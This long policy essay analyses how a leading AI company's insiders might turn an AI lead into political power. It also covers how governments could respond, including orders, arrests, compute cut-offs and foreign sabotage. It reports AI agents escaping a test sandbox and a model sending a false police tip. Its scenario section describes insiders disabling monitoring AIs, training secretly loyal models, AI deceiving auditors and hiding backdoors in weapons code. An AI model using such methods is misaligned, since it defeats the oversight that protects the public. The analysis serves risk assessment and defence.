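Everyone who held these leads still depended on other people. Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans because he had only 500 men, and the Company paid Indian soldiers because few Europeans were available. Proponents of the finish-line argument can reply that AI would supply the missing soldiers, engineers and tax collectors, and would not rebel as the Bengal army did. That reply can't be tested against history, because no earlier technology, including guns and ships, could replace allies.

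The reply also limits how far the conquistadors can serve as a precedent. They won by recruiting people, so their example supports the idea that a small group with an advantage could do the same, but it isn't evidence about a group that has replaced people with machines. Kokotajlo has recruitment in mind, and said in his talk that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military.

AI might also make everything happen faster, but that would help plotters only if it sped up their efforts to turn a lead into power more than it sped up their rivals' research and the government's response. If the whole arms race of 1945 to 1949 had run ten times as fast, the American monopoly would have lasted about five months, and the United States would have ended it with the same 170 bombs and the same pessimistic war plans.

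The speed-up would also have to be very large. Electricity took forty years to transform American industry, and fitting that change into a three-month lead would require a pace 160 times as fast. The pace would have to be about 50 times as fast for the submarine's thirteen years, and about 30 times as fast for the eight years between Plassey and the Company gaining the right to tax Bengal. These comparisons are crude, because much of the delay came from training people and overcoming their objections. An AI workforce would need no retraining and might have no objections, though the plotters would still have to wait for construction and for other people's decisions.

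Pruet and colleagues give an example of how uneven the acceleration could be. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030, the science would make a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040, when the last of the US Navy's twelve planned missile submarines would not yet have deployed. The state's hardware would be outdated before it was finished, which might give a company an opening, but only if it could build and deploy the sensors much faster than the navy builds submarines.

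The historical cases are few and all famous, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely a takeover is. They are more useful for disproving sweeping claims. A small group can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, as Clive did at Plassey, where his force was not stronger than the army it faced. Having the most powerful weapon is not always enough, and private companies have sometimes ruled states, as the East India Company did. But the Company ruled foreign states while obeying its own, and it never tried to take over its own state, as an insider power grab would have to.

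Nobody in these cases kept a lead secret until it was decisive. The United States came closest, by hiding the development of the atomic bomb from the public and most of its own government. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, far more than an AI company would have to keep quiet. Some of them were Soviet spies, so Stalin knew about the bomb before it fell on Hiroshima.

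## What could a government or a rival do after finding out?

Parliament passed its first act to regulate the East India Company sixteen years after the company's victory at Plassey. The US Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in one evening. The dispute was about hacking, and nobody accused Anthropic of plotting to seize power, but the case is the best evidence so far of how fast a government can act against a leading AI company and how much depends on whether the company obeys.

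### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners who defend software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of Amazon's report within days.

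An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using both models without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Disobeying would bring financial and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. It had done so by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

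The Commerce Department could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter. Export law lets the department send a company such a letter to impose a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

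The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Amazon's technique made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the government shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over something that anyone could do with other models.

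On 26 June the government let a group of approved American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for the tests.

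### A voluntary system that companies dare not refuse

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that imposing licensing without a statute would have been unlawful, and that the courts would have blocked it at once.

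But on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limited release, and OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers", CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

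The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in October Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made the threat explicit by vowing to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate.

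The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that two months later, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who could see it. So it is unclear whether officials get to examine models that a company never intends to release, the kind plotters would rely on.

Secret rules also help plotters who have an ally in government. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration deciding that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" and the Democratic National Committee is not. An official who had joined a company's plot could likewise hold back competitors' models and approve the company's own. All the remedies below assume that the people in charge of them want to stop the plot.

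### What the order left running

The June order stopped Anthropic from selling two models but not from using them. American employees could still lawfully run both on the company's servers, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Plotters who needed an AI workforce inside the company would have lost income but kept the workforce. Their foreign colleagues would have lost access to the models, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

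To stop internal use, the government would need a different order and a way to check that the company obeyed it. Anyone could see that Fable 5 was offline, but people outside a data centre can't easily tell what its chips are computing. The R Street Institute similarly argues that export controls in general work only for physical goods that inspectors can count and trace.

Anthropic turned down the government's request on Friday and obeyed its order the same night, while publicly disagreeing with the order. A company that expects to be in business next year behaves this way. The threat of a fine would have much less effect on executives who expected to be running the country by then.

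They might not have to defy the order openly, because they could sue. The Commerce Department's legal position was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights or source code, so the company may not have exported anything. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to every foreigner. Another company sued over the order on 23 June.

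Anthropic has fought the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked one designation, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Pentagon remove the company's products from its systems. Plotters would not need to win such a case, because they might only need a judge to suspend an order for three months while the lawyers argued.

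There is no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, so an administration has to use powers meant for other purposes. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can therefore punish an AI company severely without publishing its reasons. The same latitude would let officials act quickly in a real emergency, but it would make their accusations harder to believe.

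A government that found out could have serious trouble getting people to believe it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. When officials dislike a company this openly, its employees and the public might dismiss a true accusation of treason as part of the same quarrel. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the government turned on Anthropic.

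### Arrests, power cuts and chips

If the company ignored the order, the police could arrest its leaders. With good evidence, that would take hours or days. Arrests work best early, when only the plotters can tell the AI what to do and the AI has nothing to fight with. They could fail if the investigators missed an accomplice, or if the AI already had instructions to carry on without its owners. So the police would have to seize the accounts used to control the AI at the same time as they made the arrests.

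The government could also try to cut off the company's access to computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so officials could ask the cloud provider to end the company's access, which might take only minutes once the provider agreed. The June case began with a report from Amazon, which suggests that providers could be useful allies. If the company owned its data centres, the government could have the electricity cut or send in troops, but would then have to deal with backup generators and perhaps armed guards.

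Officials might hesitate to raid large data centres because hospitals, banks and ministries rent computers there, and some may depend on the model that the government wants to switch off. The plotters could also send copies of the model's weights abroad before the police arrived. But few places have enough chips to run millions of AI workers, so simultaneous raids on all the large sites could still stop most of those workers, even if the police missed one copy.

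Withholding new chips would work much more slowly. Suppose a company's computing power is growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate at which OpenAI would reach the 2030 forecast used in the estimates of an AI workforce. After three months without deliveries, the company would have about a fifth less computing power than it had planned. This shortfall could matter in a contest lasting years, but it would not stop a coup next month.

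The US government has become better at controlling chips, but its controls are aimed mostly at foreign companies. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule shows that officials can regulate rented computing as well as chip shipments. They would need similar power over American companies to act against one that was using an AI lead to seize power.

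### Defending with the same AI, or a rival's

A government under attack from a company's AI would want AI of its own. The quickest option might be to use the company's model, if officials already had access to it. But customers reach such models through the company's servers, so the company could cut the government off or secretly give it a worse version. A copy of the weights on government computers would be safer, though the model might still be secretly loyal to the attackers.

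A competitor's model avoids both problems and may be good enough. Anthropic's tests in June showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. But those flaws were simple, so the tests are poor evidence of whether a weaker model could keep up with Mythos 5 at its best. How well this defence works depends on the size of the lead. Preparation makes it faster, since an agency that already uses the rival's model could start using it for defence the same day, while one that has to buy, approve and install it could take months.

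The table sets out the means side by side. The times are rough judgements, apart from the hours that the June order took.

| Means | How fast it could work | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw a model or stop using it | Hours, if the company obeys | Defiance, a lawsuit, hidden internal use |
| Arrests | Hours or days, given good evidence | Unknown accomplices; AI that carries on without its owners |
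| Cutting off computers or power | Minutes to days | Large sites that the police miss; officials afraid to shut down shared services |
| Withholding chips | Months or years | The chips already installed |
| Defence with other AI | At once if already in use, otherwise months | Too large a lead; a secret loyalty |
| Foreign sabotage or attack | Minutes for a missile, months for covert sabotage | Poor intelligence, copies, fear of retaliation |

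### Do states always absorb dangerous technology?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the state will win this contest. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, he argues that nation states began by disarming warlords and aristocrats, and have since kept their monopoly on force by taking over each technology that threatened it, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. He expects them to do the same with AI. He thinks politicians will want control as soon as the danger is visible, and will not be satisfied by a company's assurance that theft or misuse is merely unlikely.

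States have sometimes failed to control a technology, and Leicht mentions the "Crypto Wars", in which governments tried to restrict strong encryption. He thinks they failed because there was nothing physical to seize, whereas AI depends on huge data centres, investors who are easily scared off, and the government's goodwill. He also expects a government that gains control of AI to keep that control, because it could use the best AI to watch for anyone else trying to build more.

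The June order fits his account well. One letter was enough, and the company responded by offering staff, computing power and early access.

Leicht's examples are less reassuring about a company that already has a decisive lead. States could bring tanks under their control because soldiers drove them and the manufacturer had no say in where they went. The maker of an AI system decides during training whom it will obey, so a government that seizes the system may still not control it. Leicht also describes a growing mutual dependence: the companies accept government control to stay competitive, and the government needs the companies for its strategic advantage and a rising stock market. This is a milder form of the dependence that worries Cotra.

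The government was not that dependent on one AI company in 2026. The Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations when Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using it. By May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from eight other technology companies on its classified systems. The June ban, however, lasted less than three weeks. Rozenshtein thought at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the ban was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. If one company were far ahead, those alternatives would not exist. The government would then have more reason to act, but it would also lose more by switching the company off.

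Leicht does not welcome the outcome he predicts. If the state takes over frontier AI, a few intelligence officials or political appointees might end up with the power that company executives would have had. He wants to divide control among civilian agencies, Congress, the intelligence services and independent outsiders.

### How soon would anyone notice?

None of these remedies can begin until somebody finds out. Two incidents in July 2026 give some idea of how long AI can misbehave before that happens. Neither was an insider plot, since no executive told the AI to do what it did and the companies had no reason to want it.

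In the first, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, and ran code on dozens of servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). Software can spread that far in a few hours, so the number of servers is a poor guide to how long the agents went unnoticed. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later wrote a long account of the incident. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating, which is a much slower response than the letter of 12 June.

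In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that it took two months to detect and report this, which the police called unacceptable. Anthropic may have noticed sooner, since the two months include the time it took to tell the police.

A plot to build weapons would leave many more traces than a single web form, which is easy to overlook. But the plotters would try to hide those traces, and they might control the monitoring. Any delay in detecting the plot would add to the government's response time. If officials could shut a company down in a week but needed two months to learn that they should, the plotters would have more than two months to work. At the fast rate of one doubling a month, their AI would be about four times as capable by the time officials found out.

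The June case went faster because an outsider had access to the model. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 as soon as it was on sale, and the government acted three days after the launch. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run that test on a model the company kept private.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Foreign governments might act even if the company's own government did not. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that sees a rival about to build superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it, so it will sabotage the project before it is finished. If every state knows this, none should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position.

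"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly drastic steps. States begin by spying, which at most companies would take only one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed employees spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might blame bad luck. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against other things the rival values.

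A developer would find it hard to protect itself. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Saboteurs could also attack it during construction.

The proposal is about states deterring other states, and it works differently when the threat comes from a few people inside a company. If China bombed a data centre in Texas to stop a chief executive's plot, it would be attacking the United States. China would do better to tell Washington what it knew so that the police could stop the plot. But Washington might not believe the warning, since China would want America's best AI company shut down even if there were no plot. Foreign sabotage becomes more useful if the plotters have already captured their own government, although by then they may be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

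The idea faces several objections even between states. A missile launch is easy to see, but the decisive step in AI could be a better algorithm running in a data center that also serves customers. A state that could not tell how close its rival was might attack too early and start a needless war, or wait too long. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by an AI that protects a site's secrets by reporting only whether the site is following the rules. Inspections might reassure governments about projects they know of, but they would not find hidden ones, and a fast intelligence explosion might be over before the inspectors had agreed on their terms.

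The punishment is also much milder than the nuclear retaliation it is modelled on. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one that bids for dominance in AI loses a project, and perhaps only some months of it, because the researchers and their ideas survive and copies of the weights may too. An ambitious government might think that worth the risk. The threat of a broken data centre adds almost nothing for plotters who already face life in prison, so it would not deter them, although sabotage itself might still stop them.

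Escalating the threat to missiles makes it frightening but harder to believe, because the target may be a nuclear power. The threat might also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hurry, hide its progress and spread its computers over many sites. Those steps would also make an insider's plot harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for agreements that states can verify, and do not expect it to last for decades.

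### Keeping exposure useful

Some proposals, including two from Cotra, are meant to ensure that people who discover a plot can still do something about it. One of hers would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would let outsiders test what insiders have, as Amazon did in June.

In 2026 American policy moved the other way. For 19 days Anthropic's American staff could lawfully use two models that the public could not, and for 12 days only a small group of partners could use GPT-5.6. Gaps this short made little difference at the time. But if capability doubled every month, a 19-day gap would leave the company's own AI about one and a half times as good as anything its customers could use. The government had reason to restrict access, because a model that is excellent at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands. A rule that anyone may buy every model would ignore that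 danger. A compromise might let a company withhold a dangerous model from the public as long as several independent buyers, including the government and some competitors, could use it without restriction.

The rule would also have to cover price and quantity. A company could technically comply by setting a very high price, or by selling its customers a thousand AI workers while running ten million of its own. The company would then still have nearly all the AI labour, even though its customers had access to the same model.

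Cotra's second proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. A model trained this way would refuse to help with an illegal takeover from the start, so the measure does not depend on anyone finding out in time. It would also keep refusing after exposure, when the plotters would most need its help.

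Its main weakness is that much of a power grab may be legal. Buying up an industry and making yourself indispensable to the army are both legal. In a crisis, the president and the courts might also disagree about what the law requires, and the model would have to follow one of them. If the plotters captured the legislature, they could change the law the model obeys.

Outside checkers would have to verify that companies followed this rule too. They would probably need to see the training data, as the successful auditors did in the experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite.

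In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups, rather than a few executives or officials, access to the most powerful AI, so that no small circle has capabilities that nobody else can match or even knows about. They also recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers, especially for the armed forces. A ministry that can replace a compromised system within days can act on a warning, but one with a single supplier may have to keep using the system while it looks for another.

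The Pentagon's eight agreements are a step in that direction, though they would help little if all eight suppliers relied on the same company's AI. The armed forces would also need to practise switching suppliers, because a first attempt during a coup would probably fail.

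## When would exposure stop mattering, and how likely is a company to get that far?

Even a government that had practised its response would lose if it learned of a plot too late. When it becomes too late depends on what the plotters have already done, because "so far ahead that nobody could stop them" can describe three very different situations. In the first, the company's AI can design a way to win. In the second, the drones, hacked systems or loyal robots in that design exist and work. In the third, the plotters have already used them, and their opponents are disarmed or willing to obey.

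### When the AI could design a way to win

If a company's AI had just become good enough to design a drone force that could seize the capital and keep the army out, the plotters would still have only a design and some computers. Police could still arrest them and a cloud provider could still switch off their chips, since the design would not prevent either. Exposure would therefore usually end the plot, just as it would have a year earlier. The government's one new worry would be that a copy of the design might have left the company.

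Exposure might still come too late to help if a plan needs only computers. Hackers who find a way into an army's autonomous weapons, for example, might go from design to attack within hours. Exposure might also fail if the country already relied on the company's AI for its defence, as Cotra fears, because officials could know about the plot and still not dare to switch the AI off. But the hackers would need an army that had handed control of its weapons to software, and a country would rely on the company that much only if the company had a very large lead.

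### When the means exist and work

Once the plotters' ten thousand drones exist, whether exposure can still stop them depends on where the drones are and how quickly they can take off. A government that finds out can bomb them if they are all in one warehouse, but it may be unable to destroy them in time if they are spread over two hundred sites and can take off within ten minutes.

Pimpale distinguishes covert capabilities, which disclosure destroys, from public ones, which can let their owner win by threat alone. He expects covert capabilities to do more harm, because their owner can't use them as a threat and has to attack to gain anything from them.

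Plotters might try to turn a covert capability into a public one by announcing it. But they would have to convince the government that they had it, and the proof might show the government how to defend itself. A nuclear test proves that a country has the bomb without helping anyone shoot down the bomber that carries it, whereas a hacker who proved that he controlled the army's drones by landing one outside the defence ministry would show the army which drones to ground. He could claim to know of other weaknesses, and the government would have to guess whether he was bluffing.

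A threat also has to remain usable after the opponent moves first. According to Pimpale, nuclear deterrence depends on leaders who are able and willing to retaliate, weapons that survive the first strike, and a punishment the attacker cares about. Plotters who wanted to deter a police raid would need much the same. AI could help with the first requirement, since a system ordered to strike if anyone arrested its owners would carry out the order even if hired guards might not. The plotters would still need weapons that a raid could not find.

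Working weapons would make exposure harmless to the plotters only if opponents could no longer use what they learned, and the plotters may not find out whether that is true until somebody tries.

### When opponents have disarmed or submitted

Exposure stops mattering once the army has lost its weapons or its commanders have accepted the new rulers, because nobody a whistleblower could warn would be able to stop the takeover. This is true even if everyone can find out exactly what happened, as everyone in Bengal could after the Battle of Plassey.

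Exposure stops mattering only with opponents who have already lost. Plotters who have disarmed their own country's forces may still have to fear foreign ones, so exposure might stop mattering at home years before it does abroad. Plotters are also less secure if an army has submitted but kept its weapons, because it could still decide to fight. But if the new rulers later fall, the cause will be a mutiny or a quarrel among them, not the discovery of a secret.

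Exposure can stop mattering before anyone surrenders. If opponents need two months to organise a response and the plotters will finish in one, exposure comes too late to stop them.

### A simple model of staying hidden

Let *h* be the chance of exposure in any given month, *c* the conversion time in months and *r* the response time in months. The plan stays unexposed for one month with probability 1 − *h*, and for *n* months with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

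The plotters don't have to stay hidden for the whole conversion. Exposure in the last *r* months does them no harm, because their opponents can't respond before they finish. They have to stay hidden for *c* − *r* months, and the chance that the plan survives is

(1 − *h*)^(*c* − *r*)

With a 10% chance of exposure each month and a response time of one month, a three-month plan survives 81% of the time (0.9²), a one-year plan 31% (0.9¹¹), and a two-year plan 9% (0.9²³). The next table adds other values of *h* for the same response time.

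| Monthly chance of exposure | Conversion takes 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 80% | 63% |
| 5% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| 10% | 81% | 31% | 9% |
| 20% | 64% | 9% | under 1% |

A slow government response helps the plotters a great deal. If the government needs six months to respond instead of one, the chance of surviving a year-long conversion with a 10% monthly risk of exposure rises from 31% to 53%. In the model, adding a month to the response time helps the plotters exactly as much as taking a month off the conversion time. They might therefore put as much effort into delaying the government through lawsuits, confusion and influential allies as into building factories faster.

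If *r* is at least as long as *c*, the plotters no longer need secrecy once they have the lead. The finish-line argument, taken literally, describes this case. Conversion would have to be so fast, or the government so slow, that opponents who learned everything on the first day would still be too late to stop it. Steckler's evidence about military equipment suggests that conversion takes a long time, and the order that took Anthropic's models offline in one evening suggests that governments can sometimes respond quickly.

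The 31% chance of avoiding exposure covers only the months after the lead exists, but the plotters may have had something to hide before then. If they also spent six months secretly building up the lead, at the same monthly risk of exposure, the chance falls to 17%.

Nobody has measured *h*, but a simple example shows what it might consist of. Suppose twenty people know about the plot, and each has a 1 in 200 chance each month of telling someone who can act. The chance that at least one of them tells is then about 10% a month. If AI took over the work of fifteen of them, that chance would fall to about 2.5%, and a plan that takes a year would survive about three-quarters of the time instead of about a third. Reducing the number of people who know is probably the most important thing that loyal AI could do for a conspiracy, and it could do this before there were any armed robots.

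### What the model leaves out

The risk of exposure would rise as the plot progressed, because a few people and some software are much easier to hide than factories, suppliers and test flights. Suppose the monthly risk is 2% for the first six months, while the AI works on designs, and 20% after that, while machines build the weapons. If the government takes one month to respond, a year-long plan survives 29% of the time, almost the same as with a constant risk. If it takes six months, the plan survives 89% of the time, compared with 53% under constant risk, because exposure in any of the high-risk months comes too late for the government to stop the plot. A slow response therefore does more harm when a plot becomes visible only near the end.

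A true warning may also be disbelieved, in which case it does not count as exposure. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone raises the alarm, but officials believe only half of these warnings, *h* is 5% and the plan that takes a year survives 57% of the time. This calculation treats warnings as independent, but officials who have dismissed one may take the second more seriously, or may have decided that the company's critics are cranks.

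Even a government that believes the warning and acts in time may fail. If its response works four times out of five, the plotters' chance of success rises from 31% to 45%, because some plans survive exposure. Once the plotters knew the police were coming, they might also attack with whatever they had finished. A half-built drone force might be too weak to take over the country but strong enough to do terrible damage, so a government would want to seize the weapons, not just announce that it knew about them.

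Finally, the plotters may be wrong about their own strength. The formula gives only the chance that a plan reaches the end unstopped. If the weapons then have an even chance of winning, a 31% chance of getting that far becomes a 16% chance of success.

The plotters could wait until they felt more certain, but if the risk of exposure is 10% a month, each month of waiting cuts their chance of staying undetected by a tenth. A group that thinks it would have a 50% chance of winning today should wait another month only if that would raise the chance above 56%, assuming it isn't exposed first. The plotters therefore have good reason to act before they are sure, which makes failed attempts more likely. They also cannot easily ask anyone for a second opinion, and the AI that tells them they are ready may be pursuing its own goals.

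### A chief executive who takes over quietly

In Alex Kastner's October 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses secretly loyal AI. The scenario is in effect about keeping *h* very low. Its dates come from the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*.

By July 2027 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI coders better than any human. The chief executive expects the government to panic soon and push him aside. He has access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations, so he asks it whether someone could secretly make all the company's models loyal to him. It tells him the main obstacle is the other AI systems that watch the research and report anything odd to human staff.

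In August he goes ahead. He claims to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he still lacks. With the monitors off, copies of his AI retrain the next model on corrupted data. The retrained model appears to follow the company's published rules while serving him. The AI Futures Project says he now holds "an essentially winning position".

By the thresholds above, he is far from winning. He commands no weapons, and one suspicious employee could still have him arrested. He can win only if nobody looks closely for the next fifteen months, which is about how long his conversion takes.

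During those months the government intervenes without knowing about the plot. The president puts OpenBrain under a committee and takes away the chief executive's special access. Neither step matters by then, because the AI runs the research and trains its successor to be loyal to the chief executive. Early in 2028 the AI helps persuade the government to shut down rival American projects and give their chips to OpenBrain. The heads of the rival companies suspect something and insist on having their own AI systems audit OpenBrain's. OpenBrain's AI recognises the tests and deceives the weaker auditors, and officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy. Late in 2028 the Pentagon asks the same AI to develop software for autonomous weapons, and it hides backdoors in the code.

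The chief executive only now has working means of taking the country by force, but he never uses them. His AI has made him popular, an ally wins the presidential election, and the chief executive ends up ruling through a powerless president. The public learns who is in charge so gradually that there is no single moment of exposure.

By the survival formula, the monthly chance of exposure has to stay below about 1.6% for the plan to have an 80% chance of lasting fifteen months against a government that could respond in one month. That is believable in the scenario because only one human knows the secret. The AI Futures Project considers whether a group would do better. More conspirators would mean more access and fewer colleagues left to blow the whistle, but AI may make human allies largely unnecessary.

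The scenario depends heavily on several assumptions: the chief executive wants power enough to commit treason, developers can give AI the goals they intend, and auditors cannot reliably find out what goals it has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges some tension between the last two. If nobody can check an AI's goals, the chief executive can't either, so he would need to be unreasonably confident that the AI was working for him.

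The scenario also gives OpenBrain a commanding lead of three to six months. Gaps in recent years have been similar, but in 2026 the companies kept overtaking each other. OpenBrain stays ahead long enough to get the government to shut down its rivals. If one of them had caught up by early 2028, its AI might have passed the audit's real test and found the hidden loyalty.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that manipulating social media and advising politicians could achieve so much. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that such subtle methods would multiply the odds of the chief executive becoming dictator by at most ten. If the odds were one in a thousand without them, they would rise only to about one in a hundred. This objection applies to the popularity campaign, but much less to the backdoors in the weapons, which could work without persuading anyone. According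 to the AI Futures Project, Kastner offered the scenario as one of a few he considered about equally likely.

### Estimates of the chances

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) gives the most detailed recent estimates. It appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, and its author posts under the name nonplus. The author estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

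The essay divides the risk into routes and gives each a probability. Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the total. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader alone add up to about 8%.

These figures combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about smaller questions. Breaking a big guess into small ones can reveal inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence. It can also make the answer very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. For example, a route with four steps would have a 6% chance if each step had a 50% chance, and a 13% chance if each had 60%. Nonplus is therefore right to give wide ranges.

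The figure for companies is low because nonplus thinks a company's main obstacle is its home government, where officials would notice the company's growing power and could act against it. In the survival model, this means *h* is high and *r* is short. Both could change, because a company that kept its best models to itself would be harder to notice, and a government that depended on those models would be slower to act.

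If a head of government joined the plot, the plotters would no longer need to hide from the official best placed to stop them, who could also tell the police to drop the case. This probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of route, and suggests that an ambitious executive's best move is to find a partner in office. The two would still have to worry about courts, legislators and the army.

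The AI Futures Project's guesses of 2% to 20% are for the chance that a single chief executive becomes dictator if AI does not take over. The company-leader figure from nonplus falls inside that range, but we should not treat this as two sources agreeing. The AI Futures guesses also cover futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, where a chief executive would have far weaker means of seizing power. The sources are also not independent, because the scenario draws heavily on work by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought.

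These figures also don't separate the chance that someone attempts a power grab from the chance that the attempt succeeds. People in the industry have long taken the possibility of an attempt seriously. The AI Futures Project quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warned against giving the company a structure that would let one person make himself dictator.

Christiano's far more alarming numbers are about a different event, an AI takeover in which the head of the company that built the AI would be as helpless as everyone else. In his Toronto lectures of November 2026, he said there was a high risk of this within three years. His figure of about 50% applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to go quite that fast. In an interview the same month, he said the risk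 over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

Christiano told his audience that there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate such figures, so one person might say 10% and another 90%, and each would be expressing an opinion.

| Source | Estimate | What would have to happen | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | About 23% | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century; AI does what its controllers intend |
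| nonplus | About 8% | The same, through a company leader alone | The same |
| AI Futures Project | 2–20% | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | AI itself does not take over |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI systems take over from humans | Developers build AI as fast and easily as possible |
| Survival model | 31% | A plot stays hidden for as long as it needs to | The plot is under way; *h* = 10%, *c* = 12, *r* = 1 |

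Comparing these percentages doesn't show which risk is greater, because each is the chance of a different event in a different set of futures. The 8% excludes every future in which AI disobeys its owners, and those are the futures that worry Christiano. If there were a 40% chance of both superintelligence this century and solved alignment, the 8% would add only about 3 percentage points to the overall risk. The 31% applies only if somebody is already plotting with a large enough lead. If the chance of that were 10%, the chance of a plot that survived would also be about 3%, but the two results would match only because of the numbers chosen here.

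The estimates can't simply be combined, because the even chance of avoiding an AI takeover applies only to the fastest development, and the AI Futures guesses were not about that case in particular. Combining them would imply a 1% to 10% chance overall that a chief executive becomes dictator. The pace of development would affect both risks. A headlong race might give one company a huge lead and also make it more likely to lose control of its AI. A slowdown under close government supervision would reduce both risks, and the AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive's takeover is less likely if alignment proves so hard that governments have to arrange a slowdown.
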